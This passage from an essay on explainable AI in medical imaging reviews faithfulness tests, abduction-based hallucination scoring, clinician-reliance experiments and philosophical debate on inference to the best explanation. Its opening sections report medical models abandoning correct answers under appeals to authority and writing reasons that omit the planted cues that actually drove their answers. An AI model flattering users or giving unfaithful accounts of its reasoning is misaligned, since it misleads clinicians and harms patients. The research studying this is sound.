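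### Planted hints and altered reasons

Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by giving a model a hint that could change its answer and checking whether its written reason mentions the hint. A typical hint, from *EchoBench* (2025), is the claim that authoritative medical blogs agree on a diagnosis of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that appeals to authority or emotion led medical models to give up correct answers in up to 75 per cent of cases, and that having the models reason step by step did not prevent this.

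A model can mention a hint in its stated reason and still choose the wrong answer the hint points to. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond What They Say*, though with coloured shapes rather than medical images. They drew marks on 50 pictures to point to a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, chose that answer 44 times and failed to mention the marks in 40 of those cases. When they added a written hint for the same wrong answer, the model mentioned hints more often but also chose the wrong answer more often. It chose that answer 49 times and mentioned at least one of the hints in 43 of those cases, but in 35 it mentioned only the written hint.

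In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) altered the reasons that two small medical models, LLaVA-Med 1.5 and MedGemma 4B, gave when answering doctors' questions about radiology images. Another language model changed one detail in each reason, such as "right" to "left", and identified the answer that the new version implied. The researchers then replaced the medical model's own reason with the altered one and let the medical model write only the answer.

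LLaVA-Med's answer followed the altered reason in 73.5 per cent of cases and MedGemma's in 61.6 per cent. Rewording the reason without changing its meaning altered at most 3.3 per cent of the answers. LLaVA-Med followed 86 per cent of changes to whether a finding was present, but only 17 per cent of changes to its side. For MedGemma, the figures were 74 and 47 per cent. The figures for side come from only 29 cases for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma, but they suggest that the side named in a reason may have little to do with the answer. Mistakes about sides can lead to operations on the wrong part of the body.

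Bhowal and colleagues conclude that both models' reasons mostly do drive their answers. This is right for the step from reason to answer. But LLaVA-Med's reasons averaged fewer than 11 words, such as "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". If someone changes "enlarged" to "normal", the edited reason is practically the new answer. The experiment also begins after the model has written its reason, so it can't show what led the model to write "enlarged". A model could respond to a chest drain, write that it found a lung edge, and then base its diagnosis on that sentence. Its answer would follow every edit to the sentence, even though the sentence was a false account of what the model had used.

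### Scoring a reason by what it assumes

Galitsky (2026), in *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations*, proposes an automatic check of how well the evidence supports an explanation. It splits the explanation into separate claims and gives each claim c a score relative to a source text S:

score = IG(c, S) + λ × L(H)

IG, the information gain, measures how far the claim goes beyond the source. If a second program, using only the source, gives the claim a probability p, and the explanation presents the claim as certain, IG is log₂(1/p) bits. H is the smallest set of extra assumptions that would make the claim follow from the source, and L(H) is the length of H in bits. λ sets how much L(H) counts toward the score, and a high score means that the source supports the claim poorly.

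Suppose a radiology report describes a collapsed lung, and a model adds that a broken rib caused it. If the second program gives this claim a probability of 1 in 64, the gain is 6 bits. The claim also assumes an injury that the report doesn't mention. If that assumption carries a penalty of 4 bits and λ is 0.5, the score is 6 + (0.5 × 4) = 8. Galitsky gives 1 to 5 bits as typical thresholds for the gain alone, so the check would reject the claim.

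The full system also generates rival hypotheses and rejects an explanation if a rival scores better. This resembles inference to the best explanation, but uses a calculated score instead of judgement, and it has the same weakness if the true explanation is not among the rivals. In tests, its average F1 score was 0.86 out of 1, compared with 0.71 for information gain alone. The tests used four sets of written questions, one of them medical, and no images. Galitsky had planted errors in 30 to 40 per cent of the explanations.

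Galitsky sets the penalty for an assumption by counting the web pages that state it, so a popular mistake gets a small penalty. He describes his own example of a bad explanation, that walking in cold water brings on gout because cold makes uric acid crystallise, as a widespread misconception. He replies that the method needs only a rough estimate of the penalty, because the result depends mostly on the information gain.

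The check can be used on a scan only if someone supplies the source as text. If the vision-language model wrote that text, a lung edge it invented would count as evidence, and "pneumothorax" would score very well. With a radiologist's description, the check could catch invented findings and diagnoses that the findings don't support, but it still wouldn't show whether the model had responded to the drain.

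### What the radiologist can check

A written reason, unlike a score of 0.94, contains a claim about the film that the radiologist can check. She can look for a thin line parallel to the right chest wall. If there isn't one, the diagnosis loses its stated support, although the patient may still have a collapsed lung. If there is one and the lung markings stop at it, she has good evidence of a pneumothorax. The evidence is just as good if a colleague pointed out the line, or if the model was really responding to the drain, because the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on how she came to look for it.

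A model's written reason adds little to its diagnosis until a radiologist checks it against the film, since models can write equally detailed reasons for films they never received. The reason also has to be specific. "The appearance is consistent with pneumothorax" doesn't tell the radiologist what to look for. If the model instead writes "no lung markings beyond the line", she can look for markings there and, if she finds none, rule out a skin fold, because the markings would continue beyond a fold.

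A physician checking the model's reasons also has to be able to read the film herself. In the GPT-4V study, physicians found more flawed reasons in the specialties where they answered more questions correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study covered only nine specialties, with one physician in each, but the result is plausible because a physician who would miss a finding when it is present is less able to notice when a reported one is absent.

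## Whether explanations help doctors catch wrong predictions

Developers often defend explanations by saying that they let doctors catch a model's mistakes. If explanations showed whether a prediction was correct, doctors who saw them should accept correct predictions more often and wrong ones less often. Experiments with medical images provide some evidence that explanations lead doctors to accept more correct predictions, but very little that they lead doctors to accept fewer wrong ones.

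### Accuracy and discrimination

Suppose a classifier labels 100 films as "disease" or "no disease" and is right about 80 of them. A doctor accepts or rejects each label, and because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong label gives her the right diagnosis. In this invented example, she reads the films once without explanations and once with them:

| Label | Doctor's response | Result | Without explanations | With explanations |
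|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Correct diagnosis | 64 | 76 |
| Right | Rejects | Mistake (under-reliance) | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong | Accepts | Mistake (over-reliance) | 8 | 12 |
| Wrong | Rejects | Correct diagnosis | 12 | 8 |

With explanations, the doctor's accuracy rises from 76 to 84 per cent, but she accepts 12 wrong labels instead of 8. Her accuracy improves because she agrees more readily with a classifier that is usually right, but she has become worse at telling right labels from wrong ones. She was twice as likely to accept a right label as a wrong one without explanations (80 per cent against 40), and is only about 1.6 times as likely with them (95 against 60). Average accuracy alone can't distinguish this result from a real improvement in catching errors.

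### Heat maps for biased models

In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from short case descriptions, which included laboratory results and a chest X-ray. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician read nine descriptions and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways. Six of the nine came with a model's predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction and 231 to see the predictions without heat maps.

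Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its heat map pointed to irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Without any model, the clinicians were right in 73 per cent of their judgements. Their accuracy then changed as follows, in percentage points:

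| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heat maps raised clinicians' accuracy only from about 62 to 64 per cent. If they had led clinicians to ignore those models, accuracy would have returned to about 73 per cent. The gain was 2.2 points, compared with 1.5 for the standard model, so the heat maps were hardly more useful when there was a serious fault to find. Most of the accuracy lost with the biased models came from a fall in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have.

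Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the faults obvious, using heat maps that highlighted only areas unrelated to the disease, and had expected clinicians to notice. But a clinician cannot tell from red over the bones that the model is estimating age. The participants were not radiologists, who might have understood the maps better.

To measure how well doctors tell correct predictions from wrong ones, researchers have to sort the individual predictions by whether they were correct. Comparing the standard and biased models doesn't quite do this, because the standard model made some mistakes and a model that predicts pneumonia for everyone over 80 will sometimes be right.

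### A box on the film or a similar film

An experiment published in *Radiology* in 2024 tested this with 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI called ChestAId. Radiologists had prepared the advice and the explanations. The advice was right on six films and wrong on two, chosen at random for each physician.

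One of the study's two variables was the type of explanation. Some physicians saw a box around the region that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw the patient's film next to a typical film of the suggested disease, which supposedly came from the training data.

| | Box on the film | Similar film |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
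| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Across all films, physicians shown boxes were right about 76 per cent of the time, and those shown similar films about 71 per cent. The whole advantage came from films with correct advice. When the advice was wrong, physicians shown boxes did slightly worse than those shown similar films, but the difference was not statistically significant, and only 429 of the 1,735 readings had wrong advice. Physicians also spent about as long on wrong advice as on correct advice, though one might expect a doctor who noticed something odd to take longer.

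Two of the films showed a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). When ChestAId identified it, physicians diagnosed it in 297 of 313 readings, or 95 per cent. When ChestAId suggested pneumonia instead, they diagnosed the pneumothorax in only 26 of 115, or 23 per cent. The physicians had looked at the film before seeing the advice but had not recorded a diagnosis, so nobody knows how many had spotted the pneumothorax and then changed their minds.

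The researchers also measured how quickly a physician's diagnosis came to match the advice, which they call simple trust. It was higher with boxes than with similar films, by nearly the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong. They interpret simple trust as reliance without verification. That may be too harsh, because a box is quicker to check than a second film, and a physician who looks inside it and agrees after five seconds has done some checking. But if physicians had been checking effectively, the boxes should have made them slower to agree with wrong advice.

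Physicians who were not radiologists benefited from the boxes only when ChestAId reported high confidence. The researchers had picked the confidence figure at random, so it gave no information about whether the advice was right. They had also drawn tighter boxes for high confidence, so these physicians may have responded to the figure or to the boxes. Physicians did not rate either type of explanation as significantly more useful, although the type clearly affected their diagnoses.

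When the advice was right, boxes led to more correct diagnoses than similar films did. Every participant saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether either was better than no explanation.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with CT or MRI scans and had them type a diagnosis for each. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

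Step-by-step reasons raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone and by 7.2 points over the single diagnosis. The other two formats brought no significant improvement over working alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. They also report how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, which allows a check on that conclusion:

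| Format | Right diagnosis, correct explanation | Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list (first item) | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 90.8% | 94.0% | no such cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis in 30.4 per cent of readings, about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. Those who saw the reasons were about three times as likely to agree with a right diagnosis as with a wrong one, and the ratio for those who saw a single diagnosis was between 2.7 and 3.6. Step-by-step reasons helped radiologists tell right diagnoses from wrong ones much better than a ranked list did, but no better than a single diagnosis with almost no explanation.

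Radiologists also agreed with correct diagnoses at least as often when the step-by-step reasons contained errors (94.0 per cent) as when the reasons were correct (90.8 per cent). If they had judged the diagnosis by its reasons, the errors should have led some of them to disagree. More probably, most recognised the correct diagnosis from the images or had already thought of it. Agreement in this experiment includes cases where a radiologist would have reached the same diagnosis alone.

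Part of the gain in accuracy came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a single diagnosis, and that one extra case could raise accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. When the team analysed only the cases in which all formats were right or all were wrong, accuracy was 94.0 per cent with step-by-step reasons and 89.6 per cent with a single diagnosis, and they found no significant effect. A separate analysis of all the cases, adjusted for whether the advice was correct, still favoured step-by-step reasons. The step-by-step format may well help doctors, but the evidence that it does so by exposing errors is weak.

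The ranked list did surprisingly badly. It contains several hypotheses, as evaluative AI does, but the first is still a recommendation. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop looking for other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete.

### Skin lesions, ultrasound and bones

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, dermatologists' average accuracy rose slightly, from 79.9 per cent with predictions alone to 82.7 per cent with explanations as well. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Everyone saw the images with predictions alone first and with explanations later, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the images twice. In the 753 readings used to study eye movements, dermatologists agreed with the AI 644 times without explanations and 658 times with them. The published results don't show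 how much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured reliance more directly. They asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation that compared parts of the image with training images. They counted reliance as appropriate if a clinician relied on the model when its estimate was better than her own, or didn't rely on it when its estimate was worse.

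When ten clinicians dated pregnancies from images, seeing the model's estimate cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations cut it to 14.3 days and raised appropriate reliance from 65.8 to 69.2 per cent, but neither change was significant. The clinicians nevertheless became slightly more confident. With explanations, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 per cent of images, while another's fell from 97 to 69 per cent. Those who said the explanations were helpful tended to improve, while some of the others got worse. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and clinicians are not trained to date a pregnancy by eye.

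A weak model can be more revealing because it gives doctors more wrong predictions to catch. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used a model that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations of arm and hand bones, although it had done well on its own test images. They showed 94 radiographers and students a heat map, then the model's diagnosis. This feedback generally improved the participants' accuracy, but not when the model was wrong.

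### Mixed results in the reviews

Reviews of many experiments find no consistent benefit from explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) counted 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance, which improved in five, did not change in six and worsened in two. These studies come from all of medicine, not only imaging, and a count gives a small experiment as much weight as a large one.

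*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heat maps and similar methods often improved clinicians' opinion of the AI, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Several studies of explanations based on examples or named concepts reported better decisions. In the ChestAId experiment, however, boxes did better than examples in the form of similar films.

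Some results are more favourable. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) reports that explainable AI improved radiologists' performance in finding lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, only seven of which contained any. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) describes an experiment that varied whether the advice was correct. Explanations improved a combined score for accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. This score is closer to measuring whether doctors catch wrong predictions, but it can rise solely because they accept more correct advice. The review also lists this experiment among three in which reliance was sometimes associated with over-reliance or related biases.

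Some explanations seem to expose particular kinds of error. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists staged lung cancer, which means judging how far it has spread. In interviews, they indicated that one type of explanation helped them check individual lesions but was not enough to assess the reasoning behind the stage. As with EvaSkan, the model's findings are easier to check than how it combines them.

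There is less evidence from pathology. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) notes that most studies of pathologists working with AI did not examine whether the pathologists still judged independently when the AI was wrong.

### What the designs leave out

Most of these experiments used vignettes or isolated images, and nobody's treatment depended on the answer. A clinician filling in a web survey may check less carefully than she would for her own patient, but in a busy department she might check even less. It is therefore hard to say whether the experiments underestimate or overestimate how often doctors catch wrong predictions.

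Exposure to the tools was also short. Participants read nine vignettes in the *JAMA* experiment, eight films with ChestAId and three examinations in the radiographers' study. Doctors who used a tool for months might learn which explanations tend to accompany its mistakes, or might stop looking at the explanations.

How often the advice is wrong also matters. ChestAId was wrong on a quarter of its films and GPT-4 on at least a fifth of its cases, but a good classifier in a hospital might be right hundreds of times in a row. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists first read ten mammograms on which a supposed AI was always right, then 40 on which it was wrong 12 times. When it was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per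 cent among very experienced ones. The ten correct suggestions may have been enough to build trust, but the experiment had no comparison group without them.

Finally, the models were old or simulated. The *JAMA* survey ended in January 2023, radiologists supplied the advice attributed to ChestAId, and GPT-4 is several generations behind current models. Newer models should make fewer wrong predictions, but they also write more convincing reasons. None of these experiments measured how well doctors reject a current model's wrong diagnosis when it comes with reasons.

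## Why the best explanation of an output does not show it is correct

A doctor who accepts a wrong label because its explanation looks good has inferred a claim about the patient from a claim about the model. That inference needs several premises, and an explanation of the model supports only one of them.

### The steps from model to patient

Suppose a classifier labels a new film "pneumothorax" (collapsed lung), and the radiologist thinks the network responded to a lung edge, the thin line at the border of a shrunken lung. Written out, her reasoning is:

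1. The best explanation of the label is that the network responded to a lung edge.
2. This film shows a lung edge.
3. A lung edge is a sign of a collapsed lung.
4. So this patient has a collapsed lung.

| Step | Evidence it needs | Does an explanation of the model supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The network responded to an edge | Edited films on which the score falls when the edge goes and holds when other things go | Yes, if someone has tested it |
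| 2. The film shows an edge | A competent reader who looks at the film | No, though it may show where to look |
| 3. An edge is a sign of the disease | Counts of edges in patients with and without a collapsed lung | No |
| 4. The patient has the disease | Steps 2 and 3, and how common the disease is in such patients | No |

Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1, because a network that has learned to respond to lung edges may also respond to a fold of skin that looks like a lung edge.

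Steps 2 and 3 also support the conclusion without step 1, since an edge the radiologist can see is good evidence whatever the network responded to. Step 1 matters more when she can't check the feature, perhaps because it is too faint. The label is then her only evidence that the feature is there, so she needs to know how often such labels are right.

Critics of explainable AI often point out that explaining an output is different from justifying it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) disputes most of these critics' points but accepts this one. The paper adds that the distinction applies to explanations in general, so even an explanation that reproduced the model's reasoning exactly would not be enough to justify accepting the output.

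### The best of a bad lot

The radiologist reached step 1 by inference to the best explanation. The best-known objection to this rule, raised by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen in 1989, is that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be the best of a bad lot. If she considers only the lung edge and a chest drain as explanations, but the network responds to the grain of a portable machine's images, she will pick a false hypothesis however carefully she compares the two.

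Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, divides the objection into two premises. The first is that testing only ranks the theories scientists have come up with, and the second is that scientists have no reason to think the true theory is among them. Believing the top-ranked theory would then be like expecting a runner to win an Olympic title solely because they are the fastest in Britain.

Lipton replies that scientists can compare a theory with its negation. One of the two must be true, so the winner can't be the best of a bad lot. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, answers that a negation usually explains nothing, so any explanation would beat its negation by this method. If you come home to a broken lock and overturned furniture, "someone broke in" explains what you see, but "nobody broke in" does not.

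"The network does not respond to a lung edge" has the same defect, since it does not explain the score. An experiment avoids this problem because the hypothesis and its negation predict different scores once someone erases the edge. But the evidence for step 1 is then the change in the score, rather than how well the hypothesis explained the original label.

Lipton's other reply is that scientists rank new theories using what they already believe, so the ranking would be unreliable if most of those beliefs were false. But those beliefs are themselves theories that ranked first earlier, so if scientists rank reliably, true theories must tend to get onto their lists. Dellsén rejects this reply too. The philosopher Stathis Psillos also appealed to background knowledge, and Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) respond in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* that the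 burden of proof lies with whoever uses the rule, so van Fraassen need only ask what reason there is to believe the truth is on the list.

Doctors can answer that question better for diagnoses than for explanations of networks. Radiologists have worked out over generations what can cause a thin line on a chest film. The effort to list what a network might respond to began only a few years ago, and in the COVID-19 case the list turned out to include the height of the patient's shoulders.

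Other philosophers change the rule. One proposal, which Lipton also makes, is to infer the best explanation only if it is good enough. Another is to infer it only if it is much better than its rivals. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, shows with an example that these conditions are still too weak. A man finds a mess in the kitchen he shares with two flatmates. He immediately blames the one he is on bad terms with and, in his anger, never thinks of the other. His explanation is plausible and he has no rival in mind, but he isn't justified in believing it.

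Davey's solution is to require a justified belief that the explanation is better than all those easily available, including any that people would find by thinking calmly, checking a textbook or asking a knowledgeable friend. A radiologist who settles on the lung edge as the explanation fails this condition, because reviews describe the drain shortcut and a colleague could have mentioned it. Davey accepts that people can then use the rule only late in an inquiry, when they know the subject well. Few hospitals know a commercial network well enough to use the rule on its outputs.

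Dellsén also thinks the rule needs revising, and suggests that a "Peircean" version would avoid the objection. In Peirce's own schema, the conclusion is only that there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. There can be such a reason whether or not the candidates include the right answer.

### Ties, and explanations that satisfy

Even if someone listed every possible hypothesis, several could fit the evidence equally well, as the two explanations of the bowel cancer risk model did. Lipton treats this as a separate problem, which in its general form would persist even if scientists had all possible data. Ties between explanations of a network are usually easier to break, because someone can edit an image to tell them apart. Until then, a radiologist following a rule that requires one explanation to be clearly better than the others would suspend judgement.

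When the evidence about a patient is evenly balanced, experiments on the network can't settle the diagnosis. Suppose the network labels two patients as having a collapsed lung because it responded to their chest drains, but only one of them still has one. More experiments with drains will not show which label is wrong.

The meaning of "best" is also unclear. If it means "most probable", the rule is only to believe what is probable, and it gives no way to recognise what is. Lipton therefore took it to mean the "loveliest" explanation, the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true. This leaves open why that explanation should be true, a problem Lipton called Voltaire's objection, after the writer who mocked the idea that we live in the best of all possible worlds.

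Many defenders reply that good explanations tend to be probable. *Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d*, which surveys these replies and adds its own, describes two ways this could work. Looking for a good explanation might be a rule of thumb that lets people approximate Bayes' rule without doing the calculation. Or virtues such as simplicity might help set the probabilities that go into the calculation. On both accounts, a satisfying explanation deserves belief only to the extent that it is also more probable.

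The paper also describes a 2013 argument by Roche and Sober that explaining something does not by itself make it more probable. Suppose records show that 60 per cent of heavy smokers like Smith have lung cancer. If we then learn that smoking causes lung cancer, we can explain the records, but the probability that Smith has cancer is still 60 per cent.

The same applies to a classifier. If a hospital has found that 30 per cent of its positive labels are correct, learning why the network gives them doesn't change that figure. The explanation becomes useful when circumstances change, just as knowing that smoking causes cancer is useful to a smoker deciding whether to stop. A hospital whose network relies on drains should expect a different figure if its surgeons start using them less. Explanations of individual labels could also be useful if correct labels tend to have better explanations than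 wrong ones.

### How much a plausible explanation is worth

In an invented example, a classifier gives 1,000 positive labels, of which 300 are true and 700 false. A doctor judges whether each label's explanation is plausible. The table shows how much she learns from this if plausible explanations accompany 80 per cent of the true labels and various shares of the false ones.

| False labels with a plausible explanation | True labels with one | False labels with one | Chance the label is true, given a plausible explanation | Chance the label is true, given an implausible one |
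|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 240 | 420 | 36% | 18% |
| 20% | 240 | 140 | 63% | 10% |
| 80% | 240 | 560 | 30% | 30% |

In the first row, the likelihood ratio is 80/60, or about 1.3. A plausible explanation therefore raises the odds that a label is true from 3:7 to 4:7, or from a probability of 30 per cent to 36 per cent. Of the 660 plausible explanations the doctor sees, 420 accompany a wrong label. In the second row the ratio is 4, which raises the probability to 63 per cent. In the third row it is 1, so a plausible explanation leaves the probability at 30 per cent.

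The ratio would have to be 21 to raise the probability from 30 to 90 per cent. It would be 21 if, for example, plausible explanations accompanied 84 per cent of the true labels but only 4 per cent of the false ones.

An explainer that nearly always produces something plausible is worth very little by this measure. If a language model writes a convincing reason for 99 per cent of the true labels and 97 per cent of the false ones, a convincing reason leaves the probability that a label is true at about 30 per cent. A developer who trains the model to write more convincing reasons, without making it better at detecting wrong labels, pushes the ratio of those two rates towards 1.

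Nobody can work out these rates by looking at the explanations alone. Someone has to collect positive labels with trustworthy ground truth, ask doctors who don't know the answers to judge each explanation, and count the results. Chapagai and colleagues did something similar for heat maps, but used a computer to measure plausibility. Their results differed between sites, so a hospital should do its own count.

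In this count, the researchers also have to separate the effect of the explanation from the doctor's own reading of the film. If she calls a heat map implausible because she can see that the lung is normal, her judgement will predict errors well even if the map adds no information. To find out what the map adds, the researchers would need to record her diagnosis before showing her the map. They could then compare true and false labels among films on which she gave the same diagnosis.

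### Reliability without explanation

If explanations are weak evidence that labels are correct, perhaps doctors should rely on tests of the system instead. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View. On this view, a doctor is justified in using an opaque system's output once the system has passed the kind of tests required of drugs and medical devices. On the opposing Explanation View, the doctor also needs an explanation of why the system produced the output.

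The philosopher Alex John London defended validation in 2019. According to Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, his main argument is that doctors already use treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands, and that causal stories about why treatments should work are often misleading. London therefore wants developers to test medical AI as drug companies test drugs, preferably in randomised trials. If a system passes, he considers its opacity no more of a problem than a drug's.

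Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a similar conclusion through a theory called computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's results if the algorithm is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence indicate reliability:

- verification and validation, which compare the algorithm's results with known solutions and with experimental data
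- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result depends on some quirk of the model
- a record of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts

For example, a hospital might use a program to calculate chemotherapy doses even though nobody can follow its calculations. The staff are still justified in trusting a dose if this kind of evidence shows that the program is reliable.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation methods can't remove the opacity. The program that draws a heat map is a second algorithm, as opaque as the one it is meant to explain, so a user who believes the map needs a reason beyond the map itself to trust that algorithm too. But researchers can test the second algorithm, for instance by erasing the parts of the image it highlights, and computational reliabilism doesn't rule out trusting an opaque explainer that passes. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*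 (Oh, 2024) applies the theory to explanation methods in roughly this way. Durán and Jongsma themselves suggest adding transparency to the list of indicators.

A reliable result does not always settle what to do. For example, an algorithm may correctly identify a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups believe the prediction but weigh the risks differently.

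Grote objects that the comparison with drugs fails when a model is used in a new place. The effects measured in a good drug trial often carry over to ordinary patients, but a model's accuracy can fall sharply at another hospital in the same city. He also finds computational reliabilism too vague to apply. Its formal definition requires a reliable system to be right more often than an unreliable one, so a model only slightly better than a poor predecessor would count as reliable.

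Holm argues that validation is not enough when doctor and patient decide together. In an example he takes from Bjerring and Busch, an accurate but opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. She will want to know why this is better than the alternatives, and "the system is usually right" is a poor answer. Her right to make an informed choice is a good reason to want an explanation, but the recommendation can still be wrong even if the explanation helps her choose.

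### How the system was built and used

Theunissen and Browning (2022) argue in *Putting explainable AI in context* that accuracy figures and explanations of single outputs both depend on what they call an institutional explanation. This is an account of how people designed, tested and deployed the system, including where its data came from, what its developers assumed, and who checks that it still works.

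They illustrate this with a neural network that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. Doctors thought this must be a mistake, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But hospitals treated these patients sooner and more intensively, so fewer of them died. The prediction was accurate for patients who received the usual care, but it would be dangerous to conclude from it that patients with asthma needed less care.

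To clear up the confusion, the doctors needed to know that the network predicted deaths under the usual care, which is a fact about the data. They could not have learned this from the network's accuracy or from an explanation of one patient's score, even though that explanation would correctly have named asthma as the main reason.

A Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease was about 90 per cent accurate on well-lit, centred photographs of the retina. In clinics, many photographs were dark, blurred or off-centre, and the system often couldn't read them. The accuracy figure was correct for the test photographs, and someone who knew what those photographs were like could have anticipated the failure.

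Theunissen and Browning stress that such an account can go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted a program that predicted which patients would get worse, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning regard this as defensible at the time, since the alternatives were also poor. Eight months later the virus, the patients and the treatments had changed, and continuing to use the program without an independent test was no longer defensible.

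Their argument shows that nobody can interpret an accuracy figure without knowing which patients and conditions it applies to. It is less clear that an institutional explanation alone gives a doctor much reason to believe a label. A company can describe careful design and regular audits and still have an inaccurate product, so the doctor also needs the audit results.

### In defence of approximate explanations

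The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation produced after the fact must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, people could use it instead of the model. Hatherley and colleagues reply that an approximation can still be useful, since people rely on human experts' explanations even though these rarely describe the process that actually led to the judgement. Holm makes a similar point with the ideal gas law, which is simplified but still helps people understand how real gases behave.

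Hatherley and colleagues claim three benefits for approximate explanations. One is functional understanding, the ability to predict how the output will change if the input changes. For example, a doctor who learns from an explanation that a drain raises the score can expect false alarms in patients with drains, provided the explanation is accurate on that point.

Another claimed benefit is that doctors make better decisions. Hatherley and colleagues cite the experiment on lung lesions, in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the black-box system alone. This claim is empirical, and the trials as a whole have had mixed results.

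They also argue that explanations help doctors justify their decisions, especially alongside information about the system's reliability and development. They point out that a justification need not be the real reason for a decision. For example, a manager may reject a proposal because she fears for her own position but say there is no money for it. If there really is no money, that is still a good reason to reject it.

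They concede that such a justification poorly predicts what she will do next, since she would reject the proposal even if the money became available. A plausible but unfaithful explanation of a label has the same weakness. "There is a lung edge" may be an excellent reason to diagnose a collapsed lung, but if the network responded to the drain, it will give the same label to the next patient with a drain, even if there is no edge.

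### Who can answer for the output

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, raises a problem that high accuracy would not remove. Scientists can't check all of each other's work, so they have to trust colleagues, and she argues that it makes sense to trust only someone who can be held responsible. Trust differs from reliance because it can be betrayed. A climber relies on her rope, but the rope can't betray her as a person could. Scientists may rely on an instrument they don't understand as long as somebody understands it and answers for it, but nobody can do that for an opaque AI system.

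Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that people's minds are opaque too. He imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to protein deposits called amyloid plaques, and says that she trained on thousands of scans and that her previous diagnoses have been highly accurate. Nobody can verify that the plaques led her to the diagnosis, but her colleagues would accept her justification. Peters thinks an AI system with a good explanation method could in principle offer the same kind of justification.

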